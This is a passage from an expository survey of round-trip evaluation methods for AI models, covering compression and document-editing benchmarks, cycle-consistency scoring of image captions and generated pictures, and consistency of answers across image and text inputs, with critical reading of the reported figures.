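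A person can also compare the original request with its round-trip translation. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet assistant that turns a request into code, then translates the code back into plain language for the user, who never sees the code. In a study with 24 people, those who saw these translations understood the assistant's abilities better than those given general advice on phrasing requests.

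### Encoding and decoding without loss

Code passes unit tests if it behaves correctly on the cases they cover. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, January 2026) sets a stricter test, which requires recovering every character of the original text. It uses four lossless compression algorithms. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into "a, 3 times; b, once". LZW replaces repeated strings with numbers from a growing dictionary, arithmetic coding turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1, and Huffman coding gives common characters shorter patterns of bits.

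A model reads an encoder or decoder program and an input, such as a log file or a table, and has to work out the output without running the program. In the basic tasks, it encodes given the encoder and decodes given the decoder. In two harder variants, it must decode given only the encoder, or encode given only the decoder. The real programs provide the correct answer for each task, so the test shows which direction failed, unlike an ordinary round trip.

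Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on 250 inputs. The table shows results for QwQ-32B, the best model overall, before and after training on worked examples. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is exactly right.

| Algorithm | Encoding (%) | Decoding (%) | Encoding after training (%) | Decoding after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
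| LZW | 18.0 | 12.6 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 2.3 | 78.6 | 30.8 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 35.0 |

Success in one direction did not reliably predict success in the other. With arithmetic coding, QwQ-32B encoded over a quarter of the inputs correctly but decoded only 2.3%, so hardly any could complete the round trip with both steps correct. No model produced a correct Huffman encoding when given the encoder. The figures after training are rough because the test sets appear to have been very small. For example, 78.6% and 30.8% could be 11 of 14 and 4 of 13.

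Maveli and colleagues also tested self-correction on some of the arithmetic-coding problems. The model criticised its own answer, then either kept or rewrote it. The first round of revision helped, most of all on the two harder variants, and the second added little. Even the first gain is probably overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one. This prevented the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, which can't be done when the correct answer is unknown.

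The test included no leading commercial models, and any model allowed to run the program would solve every problem immediately. The test measures how well a model can follow an algorithm without running code, a skill that matters less for everyday programming than for tasks with no program to run.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Editing an office document is usually such a task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and Python programming. The benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents, each with 5 to 10 editing tasks and an inverse for every task.

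One task is to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its inverse is to merge the files back into one in date order. Some edits would normally destroy information. For example, reordering the sections of a report loses the original order, so the instruction requires the model to record that order in a separate file.

The model carries out each instruction in a new session with no memory of the last. It receives the document, usually 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need. Ten round trips follow one another, each starting from whatever the previous one left behind, which makes 20 interactions. The score after $k$ interactions is

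$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity program for each domain. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. General-purpose measures didn't reproduce these scores well. Even GPT 5.4, as a judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with them when the two documents were of similar length.

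They tested 19 models, six of which appear below.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models, which were the frontier models of the time, had lost an average of 25% in score by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The score drops for altered content as well as missing content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

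Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning the files essentially intact. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain in which most models were ready, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models also tended to do better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging, caused more damage than local changes.

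### Whether the models attempted the edits

A model could get a perfect score by returning the document untouched. To see whether this happened, Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to classify a sample of 12,409 individual edits as attempted or not, regardless of whether the result was right. They gave it the instruction and the document before and after each edit.

The model attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of the sampled round trips and in 82.3% of those that scored below 20, so most of the low scores came from attempted edits that went wrong. The sample deliberately included round trips from every range of scores, so these percentages don't describe the experiment as a whole.

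Partial attempts are more of a problem, because a half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse than a complete one. They made up 16.7% of the sample and 9.5% of the edits in round trips that scored 98 or more, so some of the high scores reflect an easier task than the one in the instructions.

Laban and colleagues also assume that the second edit rarely cancels an error in the first, arguing that language models don't make systematically opposite mistakes. This may not hold, since a back-translation model regularly restored a "must" that the translation had weakened in Oksanen's farm manuals. But both cancelled errors and partial edits make the models look better than they are, so neither can explain the losses.

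### Steady loss and sudden loss

If a model lost a steady 3% of a document in each round trip, the share left after ten would be

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

or about 74%, close to the frontier average of 75%. A rate of damage that seems tolerable for one task can therefore ruin a quarter of a document by the end of a long project.

The average would also be 74% if 48 documents out of 100 came back perfect and the other 52 lost half their content. The actual results look more like this second case. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip, and these failures account for 81% to 97% of each model's total loss.

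| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 interactions (%) | After 10 (%) | After 20 (%) | Share of total loss from critical failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 26.6 | 38.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7 | 40.4 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9 | 42.5 | 55.2 | 80.9 |

Checking only the first edit is risky, even if that edit is perfect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 90% of runs had no critical failures after the first round trip, but more than a third had failed critically by the tenth. Reviewers would do better to look for one large error after every edit than to estimate overall quality from the first few.

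Early scores also didn't reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip. If it had kept losing the same proportion each time, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. The losses may have slowed because the tasks repeat, and content that is already gone can't be lost again. GPT 5.4's score still kept falling, and was below 60 after 100 interactions.

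Final scores were lower for longer documents. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average, and often rewrote whole files instead of making small changes with code. In a small trial of image editing with nine models, the best final scores were around 30.

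### What DELEGATE-52 leaves out

Laban and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool. The scores don't measure a model's overall ability, whether it completed the task a user wanted, or whether the user was satisfied. They also warn that the simple set of tools in the experiment doesn't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage by checking their work. That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements to support it.

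According to the note, strong models lose 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the original results, and the average loss on Python is under 1%. The 25% figure was an average over three models, so it is consistent with this wider range.

The test is also limited to edits that can be undone. Improving the style of a letter has no exact inverse, so a round trip can't show whether a model does it well. Newer models may also do much better than any of the 19 tested. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which was released 16 months later by Laban and colleagues' count.

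A long chain of steps does not in itself cause heavy information loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed a message along six times with instructions to preserve it. With a strong model, questions about the final message still recovered at least 97.3% of the expected information in every message format. The paper concludes that heavy losses require either a weak model or steps that transform the content, as the edits in DELEGATE-52 do.

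One remedy is to check each edit before saving it. In *RevGuard* (2026), a language model first drafts a contract that states which parts of a document an edit may change and which must stay the same. A second model reviews the draft, and ordinary code then enforces the contract. In a stress test with planted faults, the system saved none of them, while a method that applied broad changes without such contracts saved more than a hundred per set of documents. Unlike a round trip, this check examines the edit itself, so it also works on edits that have no inverse, but it depends on the contract being right.

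### Regenerating the question from the answer

A round trip can also help choose between several answers to one question. CCQA, the method by Kim and Yoon that combines voting with cycle-consistency, uses one when no answer gets at least three votes out of five. A second model writes a question to fit each solution, and the method scores each new question $q_i$ against the original question $q$:

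$$\text{score}_i = 0.4 \cdot \text{BLEU}(q_i, q) + 0.6 \cdot \cos(q_i, q)$$

The cosine similarity compares the meanings of the two questions, and the solution with the highest score wins.

In one problem, Marco and his father picked 30 pounds of strawberries together, his father's weighed 11 pounds, and the goal is to find the weight of Marco's. A correct solution subtracts 11 from 30 to get 19, and the second model can recover the question from it. Another solution might treat the 30 pounds as Marco's alone and add 11 to get 41. From that, the second model would probably write a question about the total weight, which is a poor match for the original. But a solution that subtracts 11 from 30 and gets 21 would lead back to the original question just as well as the correct one. The method should therefore be better at catching misread questions than arithmetic errors.

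The eight models in the experiment were small, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They were too weak to write the questions themselves, so Kim and Yoon trained a separate 258-million-parameter model, Flan-T5, to write them. Its training questions came from three of the six benchmarks in the experiment, but from different parts of them.

CCQA was more accurate than plain voting in 36 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in 7 and less accurate in 5. The average gain was only 0.9 percentage points. The largest gain was 5 points, or nine more correct answers, for Llama 3.2 3B on the 180 arithmetic problems in MultiArith.

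Gains look small partly because the method can only change an answer when the vote has no clear winner, which was the case for 36% of GSM8K questions. On those, the regenerated questions raised accuracy from 19.2% to 22.1%.

The biggest improvement on questions without a winning answer was on StrategyQA, from 36.9% to 48.0%, but much of this gain may come from picking a solution that gave any answer at all. If five solutions all answer a yes-or-no question, one answer must get at least three votes, so each question without a winner must have had at least one solution with no readable answer. The 48% is also about what guessing would achieve.

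In its present form, CCQA would seldom check the reasoning of stronger models, because it skips that check when the answers are unanimous, even if they are wrong. The six stronger models in Ku's LSAT test were usually unanimous.

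## Round trips between images and text

Comparing the original image with the one produced by a round trip is harder when the trip passes through a caption, because a caption can't describe everything in a photograph. "Two dogs on a beach" is true of countless pictures, so even a perfect captioner and a perfect image generator won't reproduce the original. The score can only measure how similar the two images are, and it depends heavily on how similarity is defined.

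The trip can start from a picture or from a text, and Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, use both directions. To score a caption, they give it to a text-to-image model and compare the new picture with the original, using DreamSim, a measure of image similarity modelled on human perception. To score a picture drawn from a prompt, they have a vision-language model caption it, then compare the caption with the prompt using SBERT, a model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. If $x$ is an image, $y$ a text, $G$ the text-to-image model and $F$ the captioner, the two scores are

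$$s(x \to y) = \text{sim}_{\text{image}}\big(x,\ G(y)\big) \qquad\qquad s(y \to x) = \text{sim}_{\text{text}}\big(y,\ F(x)\big)$$

The first loop can also evaluate the text-to-image model. In *Image Regeneration* (2024), GPT-4V describes a reference picture, and a text-to-image model scores well if the image it generates from that description matches the reference. Because both models affect the score, a fair ranking of captioners requires using the same text-to-image model for all of them, and vice versa.

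### How the measures handle a wrong count or colour

Suppose a photograph shows three brown dogs on a beach, but the caption is "Two brown dogs on a beach". The text-to-image model follows the caption and draws two brown dogs. There are several ways to measure how similar the drawing is to the photograph, and some would not detect the missing dog.

The crudest measure subtracts the two pictures pixel by pixel. It would give a poor score here, but also for the correct caption, because the drawn dogs would be in different places. LPIPS, a learned measure that mainly compares structure, is less sensitive to small differences but still depends on the layout. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can reduce each picture to a list of numbers that describes its overall content. Both pictures show brown dogs on a beach, so one dog fewer may hardly change the numbers.

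DreamSim considers both fine and general features, so it is more likely to detect the missing dog. But Bahng and colleagues note that it often weights the foreground more than the background. If the caption described the dogs correctly but called a distant red umbrella blue, the score might barely change.

An object detector can compare the counts more directly. Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, match objects in the photograph with objects in the drawing so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Each matched pair adds 1 minus its similarity, and each unmatched object in the photograph adds 1. If two of the photograph's three dogs are matched with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the third is unmatched, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3. If the drawing also had a third dog, matched with a similarity of 0.8, the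 total would be 0.5. The paper describes the penalty of 1 only for missing objects, so it is unclear how the method treats a caption that adds a fourth dog.

Sentence comparison has a similar weakness in the other direction. If the prompt asks for three dogs and the returned caption mentions two, the sentences differ by one word and mean nearly the same thing. In an example on Bahng and colleagues' project page, the prompt describes a dock with containers, potted plants and "a building with a blue porch". The caption for the best of twelve pictures described "a small blue house" on a dock with potted plants and omitted the containers, but still scored 0.81. Either the picture or the caption had moved the colour from the porch to the house.

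### Scoring captions without reference captions

Researchers usually test a captioner by comparing its output with captions that people wrote for the same pictures. These references are expensive, and a correct caption can score badly because it mentions different details. Image2Text2Image, an earlier method that Bahng and colleagues describe, instead generates a new picture from the caption and compares it with the original using features from CLIP or DINOv2, another image model.

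CAMScore, a method from Cui and colleagues, compares the original picture with the redrawn one in five ways: by pixels, overall content (using CLIP), matching objects, object positions, and depth. A small neural network combines the results into one score. CAMScore needs no reference captions, but it does depend on human labels, because Cui and colleagues trained the network to reproduce human ratings.

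The table compares CAMScore with three other measures. SPICE uses reference captions, while CLIPScore and PAC-S compare the caption directly with the photograph. The first three columns of results give Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the measure and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column shows how often the measure chose the caption that most people preferred.

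| Measure | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | Pascal-50S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.517 | 0.244 | 0.388 | 78.7 |
| CLIPScore | 0.511 | 0.344 | 0.498 | 80.9 |
| PAC-S | 0.539 | 0.360 | 0.515 | 82.4 |
| CAMScore | 0.548 | 0.375 | 0.534 | 85.8 |
| CAMScore without overall content | 0.432 | 0.247 | 0.351 | 78.2 |

CAMScore has the best results, but its lead over PAC-S is small. On Flickr8k-Expert, excluding ties, CAMScore agrees with the raters on about 77.4% of pairs and PAC-S on about 77.0%. Some of the lead may come from fitting CAMScore to human ratings, which neither PAC-S nor CLIPScore learned from. Most of the round trip's contribution also comes from the CLIP comparison of overall content. Without it, CAMScore falls well below CLIPScore, which generates no images.

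The strongest evidence for CAMScore comes from the hardest pairs in Pascal-50S, where people wrote both captions and both are correct. CAMScore picked the preferred caption 68.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PAC-S and 55.9% for CLIPScore. When one of the two captions was wrong, all three were right at least 99% of the time.

Much of the Flickr8k data resembles those easy pairs. A retrieval system chose its captions from a pool of existing ones, so a wrong caption is usually a true description of some other photograph. Current captioners are more likely to describe the right scene with one false detail, and a high correlation on Flickr8k is weak evidence that a measure would detect that kind of error.

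CAMScore also works less well on drawings. For a doodle of sweets, people rated the caption "A doodle of various sweets" at 0.89 and "A photo of various sweets" at 0.42. CAMScore gave them 0.52 and 0.58, which ranks the wrong caption higher. Cui and colleagues blame the object detector, which works poorly on pictures that aren't photographs.

### Learning from 866,000 comparisons

Redrawing a picture for every caption is slow, so Bahng and colleagues (ICCV 2025) used round trips only to produce training data. They then trained a small model, CycleReward, to judge directly how well a picture and a text match.

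The captions came from 11 vision-language models, each of which described the same 7,600 detailed photographs. The models ranged from 0.5 to 40 billion parameters and included older ones that tend to write short or false captions, so that some captions would be clearly worse than others. Stable Diffusion 3 recreated the photograph from each caption, and in each pair of captions, the one with the higher DreamSim score was labeled as preferred.

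Four text-to-image models each drew three pictures for every prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, captioned all twelve, and SBERT compared each caption with the prompt. Eleven captions make 55 possible pairs, and twelve pictures make 66. After filtering, 398,000 caption comparisons and 468,000 picture comparisons remained, for a total of 866,000.

CycleReward has 477 million parameters and starts from BLIP, a model already trained on images and text. It gives each picture and text a single score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the winner of each comparison:

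$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two captions score 2 and 1, for example, the first has a predicted 73% chance of winning. Bahng and colleagues trained one version on the caption comparisons, another on the picture comparisons and a third on both. They then measured how often each method agreed with human preferences on 1,000 pairs from each of five datasets, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

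| Method | RLHF-V, captions (%) | POVID, captions (%) | HPDv2, images (%) | Pick-a-Pic v2, images (%) | ImageRewardDB, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
| Cycle-consistency score, raw | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 54.5 |
| CycleReward, caption comparisons | 63.9 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 60.2 |
| CycleReward, picture comparisons | 57.1 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 60.2 |
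| CycleReward, both | 66.5 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 61.3 |

The raw score matched people's preferences 54.5% to 61.2% of the time, which is weak evidence about any single pair. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the lowest is barely distinguishable from chance. On average, when one caption or picture has the higher raw score, the odds that people prefer it are about 1.4 to 1. The combined version of CycleReward matched people's preferences 61.3% to 67.7% of the time, which raises those odds to about 1.9 to 1.

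*ImageReward* (2023), an earlier study of image preferences, found that people agreed with each other only about 65% to 73% of the time. Perfect agreement between round-trip scores and human preferences is therefore unrealistic, at least for pictures. People also care about beauty and style, which a round trip doesn't measure.

Two entries in the table look odd. Bahng and colleagues report that the combined version has the highest average agreement, 65%, but the version trained only on pictures averages 66% because of its 78.2% on POVID. The 78.2% may be a misprint. GPT-4o's 24.8% is even stranger, since reversing its choices would give about 75% agreement with people. Counting ties as disagreements or mixing up labels could explain it. Either way, the comparison with GPT-4o is poor evidence that CycleReward is the better judge of pictures.

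Results on further tests were mixed. On 4,870 images with detailed captions, the combined version ordered 60.5% of caption pairs correctly, compared with 56.5% for the raw score, but the correct order was based on the average scores of three AI models, not on human ratings. On GenAI-Bench, which does use human ratings, the combined version scored 55.5% and the raw score 52.5%. VQAScore, a simpler method that uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text, reached 64.1%. Its model is much larger than CycleReward, but it needs no round trip.

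### Why the trained model beats its own labels

A model trained on a noisy score can end up more accurate than the score, partly because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, as they do in a majority vote. The model can't fit every label, so it learns the general tendency, such as a preference for captions with the right colours, and doesn't reproduce many of the mistakes.

Bahng and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of randomness on the raw score by generating several images from each caption and averaging the results. The gains tapered off after about five images, and the average never came close to CycleReward, which suggests that randomness is not the raw score's only problem.

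The remaining errors depend on the picture being scored rather than on the particular drawing it is compared with. In one example, the text is "a red bird is next to a blue berry", and the choice is between a photograph of a red bird and one of a blue bird. The text-to-image model correctly drew a red bird, but its pose and composition happened to resemble the photograph of the blue bird, so that photograph got the higher raw score. More drawings wouldn't help much if the model usually draws birds in that pose. CycleReward scores the photograph against the text without an intermediate drawing, and over thousands of training pictures such coincidences should favour the wrong picture about as often as the right one.

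Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they trained the caption version on 1,000 photographs instead of the full set, its accuracy on detailed captions fell from 58.0% to 52.9%, below the raw score's accuracy. Training it to predict the exact cycle-consistency score, instead of the winner of each comparison, reduced its accuracy to 41.9%. One likely reason is that the exact score also depends on how hard a photograph is to redraw, which cancels out when two captions of the same photograph are compared.

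BLIP's earlier training must also help, but the main comparison doesn't include BLIP on its own, so it doesn't show how much. A model built on BLIP and trained with human preferences, mostly for short prompts, scored 50.7% on the same test, so BLIP's knowledge isn't enough by itself to judge detailed captions.

Like voting, averaging does not remove systematic errors. If Stable Diffusion 3 always draws reflections badly, captions that mention reflections will tend to lose comparisons, and CycleReward will learn to give them lower scores.

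### Training a captioner on the score

Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, train a captioner on the cycle-consistency score itself. (The related method *R-C2* rewards a model for recovering an answer instead of a picture.) The captioner writes eight captions for a photograph, Stable Diffusion 3 redraws the photograph from each one, and DreamSim scores the results. If caption $i$ scores $R_i$, its advantage over the others is

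$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training makes captions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The drawing model doesn't change, and it starts from the same random noise for all eight captions, which removes some of the luck.

Subtracting the mean score removes the effect of a photograph being hard to redraw. However, dividing by the standard deviation spreads eight nearly equal scores as widely as eight very different ones, so accidental differences between equally good captions can influence training. Bahng and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding nearly tied comparisons.

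Krestenitis and colleagues trained four captioners on about 83,000 everyday photographs without captions. They measured hallucination with MMHal, a set of 96 difficult questions about images. A language model grades the answers from 0 (fully hallucinated) to 6.

| Captioner | MMHal score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.63 | 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.78 | 4.09 |
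| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.85 | 4.02 |

All four improved, but with only 96 questions the two smallest gains could easily be due to chance. The largest gain is also doubtful, because the same 3-billion-parameter model fell from 57.5 to 56.0 on Hall-Bench, another test of hallucination. The two smaller models rose on Hall-Bench by 2.1 and 0.4 points.

The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the training itself. The 2-billion-parameter model's MMHal score rose by 0.08 with DreamSim and by 0.31 with CLIP, but fell by 0.14 with LPIPS. LPIPS also lowered the model's score on a test of caption content from 69.7 to 64.1, and it had done badly in Bahng and colleagues' tests too. A captioner can't control exactly where the drawing model puts each object, so a measure that depends on structure may penalise good captions for differences in placement.

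CycleCap's effect on the captions themselves is clearer. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% on the number of objects and from 89.7% to 90.4% on their colours. When Krestenitis and colleagues trained the same model on Bahng and colleagues' caption comparisons, neither figure improved.

The captions also became much longer. The original model described a photograph of a snorkeller in about 90 words, while the trained one used about 260, including the detail that the snorkeller "appears to be a woman with long hair tied back". Longer captions naturally do better on tests of how much of a picture they cover, but they also leave more room for false details, which the reward may not penalize. Bahng and colleagues limited captions to 77 tokens because they found that Stable Diffusion 3 could take no more. If the same limit applied during CycleCap's training, an invented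 detail in the second half of a long caption would not have lowered the reward.

Bahng and colleagues trained an older captioner, Qwen-VL-Chat, on their round-trip comparisons, which raised its MMHal score from 2.99 to 3.11. A similar number of comparisons labelled by GPT-4V raised it to 3.32. The GPT-4V comparisons covered many kinds of task besides captioning, so they may have suited the test better. Even so, these results give no evidence that round trips reduce hallucination more than a strong AI judge would.

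### Recovering the prompt from the picture

In the other direction, a round trip can test whether a picture follows its prompt. The usual version has two weak points: the captioner may mention the wrong things, and the sentence measure may overlook a wrong number. SpectraReward, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, introduced in July 2026, avoids both by never writing a caption. A vision-language model receives the picture $x$ and the original prompt $y$, and the method reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the prompt in turn. The reward is the average log-probability over the $T$ tokens, leaving out the first:

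$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ x)$$

In one test, the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five. Compared with a correct picture, the probability dropped mainly for the word "Two". In another test, a chair replaced a guitar, and the probability of "guitar" dropped sharply. A wrong count therefore directly affects the score, whereas comparing sentences by their general meaning could miss it.

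A small error in a long prompt can still have little effect on the average. If the probability of "two" falls from 50% to 5%, its logarithm falls by 2.3, which lowers the average by 0.23 over ten tokens but by only 0.023 over a hundred. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each token's score before averaging. This improved results on one set of long prompts but slightly worsened them elsewhere, so they kept the simple average.

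Some prompts are easier to predict than others, whatever the picture shows. This would distort a comparison between prompts, but the training method compares only pictures generated from the same prompt, so the effect cancels out.

The researchers used the reward to train BAGEL, a model that can draw and interpret pictures. The table compares ways of using BAGEL's own judgement as the reward. GenEval checks the objects in each picture, and TIIF tests how well pictures follow short and long instructions.

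| Reward | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

In training, asking whether the picture shows what the text describes hardly helped. VQAScore, which asks the same question, gave the best results in Bahng and colleagues' GenAI-Bench test, but it used a different model and ranked finished pictures, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A generator can learn to exploit a scoring model's mistakes during training, so a good ranking method may be a poor training target.

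Larger judges weren't always better. With judges from the Qwen3-VL family, BAGEL's GenEval score was 87.8 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, 88.3 for the 30-billion one and 86.8 for the 235-billion one. It scored higher, 89.5, when it judged itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that BAGEL judges its own pictures well because its two halves learned from the same data. The differences are small, and some could be due to chance in training.

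Shared training also has a drawback, because BAGEL's own reward can't correct an error that both halves share. The benchmarks scored the pictures separately, so the gains show that training did more than make BAGEL more self-consistent, but they don't rule out shared errors on subjects the benchmarks don't cover. SpectraReward also improved two other generators with a separate judge. For instance, Qwen-Image's score on GenEval2, a harder version of GenEval, rose from 32.4 to 60.1.

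### How the other model distorts the score

An example on Bahng and colleagues' project page shows how much a caption's score can depend on the model that turns it back into an image. Eleven models captioned a photograph of a snowy town square. The highest-scoring caption, at 0.64, came from a model with 2 billion parameters. A caption that read only "a snowy street with people walking" came fourth at 0.59, ahead of detailed captions from models with 26, 34 and 40 billion parameters, which scored between 0.51 and 0.55.

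The short caption is true but leaves most details open, so Stable Diffusion 3 drew a typical snowy street, which happened to resemble the photograph. A detailed caption specifies more objects that the model can put in the wrong place, such as the large Christmas tree mentioned in one of the losing captions. The length limit also hurt detailed captions. The 40-billion-parameter model's caption breaks off just as it begins to describe the foreground.

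Errors in image generation can reverse a comparison between two captions. In one case, "Broccoli soup" beat "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin" because of such an error. Captioning errors can also reverse a comparison between images. An image that faithfully showed a snow-covered riverbank lost because LLaVA's caption for it contained details that didn't match the prompt.

Such errors favour whatever the drawing model handles well. If it can't draw a chess position correctly, a caption that gives the right position scores no higher than one that gives the wrong position, so training a captioner on the score doesn't reward it for reading the board accurately. Better models should reduce the problem. When Bahng and colleagues captioned the pictures with InternVL2-26B instead of the smaller LLaVA, the resulting reward model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.2% on detailed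 captions but fell from 55.2% to 54.5% on pictures.

A text can also reproduce a picture without being a good description of it. *PROVE* (2026) compares methods that search for a prompt to recreate a given picture, and it uses three similarity measures so that a meaningless prompt can't rank first by scoring well on just one. A captioner trained on a single measure can likewise learn to write captions that score well but describe the picture poorly, much as CycleGAN's networks learned to hide a signal in their maps. CycleCap limits this risk by penalising captioners that drift too far from their original behaviour.

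Details in a picture that the prompt never mentioned are hard to score. If a captioner describes them, its caption becomes less like the prompt, so a round trip tends to favour plain pictures. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment* (2025) reports the same tendency in other scores that compare pictures with text, and warns that training on them can make the best generators worse. SpectraReward may have the opposite weakness. If a picture shows the two cats in the prompt and also a dog, "two cats" is still a likely description, so the dog may lower the score very little.

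Developers can handle unwanted additions to an image separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a reward for showing what the prompt requested with another that penalises these additions. It also uses a reward based on human preferences to cover visual quality, and a penalty for tricks that generators had already used to raise their scores.

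## Comparing answers given to an image and to the same content as text

A third check compares a model's answers to the same question when the content is given as an image and as text. For example, the model can get a shop's web page as a screenshot and then as HTML. Because this check compares answers instead of pictures, it doesn't need a measure of how similar two pictures are.

If a question has one right answer and the image and text contain the same information, two different answers show that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Matching answers can still both be wrong, because a model that misunderstands the question can make the same mistake with the image and the text.

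### How REST builds matching versions

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a benchmark that presents each question as text, as an image of black text on a white background, and as a mixture of the two. The questions come from MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics). REST also includes 150 new puzzles with simultaneous equations, which no model could have seen during training.

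A model may answer differently because it misread the image, so van Sprang and colleagues tried to rule out misreading. They dropped questions that had more than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting code, then asked each model to transcribe every image. The main results count only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. Transcription was a separate request, though, so a model that transcribed an image correctly may still have misread it while solving the problem.

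The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer to all three versions ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Including the misread questions lowered this share by at most 1.6 percentage points for any of the 15 models, so reading errors explain little of the inconsistency.

The lowest scores partly measure weakness at the task. Phi-3.5 solved about 1% of the equation puzzles and never gave the same answer to all three versions, as one would expect from a model that produces a new wrong number each time. Some conflicts may also be unrelated to images, since rewording a prompt can change the answer to a question that is difficult for the model. The two best models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what they can do.

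### How often matching answers are wrong

Van Sprang and colleagues don't report how often all three answers were the same and wrong, but their other figures give it. Let $A$ be the share of questions with three matching answers, $U$ the share that the model solved in at least one version, and $F$ the share of those that it failed in another version. The model then solved $U(1-F)$ of the questions in all three versions, and the share with three matching wrong answers is

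$$W = A - U(1-F)$$

For GPT-5-mini on MMLU, this is 85.8% − 93.4% × (1 − 0.133), or 4.8%. The table shows the same calculation for five models, and a likelihood ratio for checking the text answer.

| Model | Text answer correct (%) | All three answers match (%) | All three match and are wrong (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
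| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 74.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
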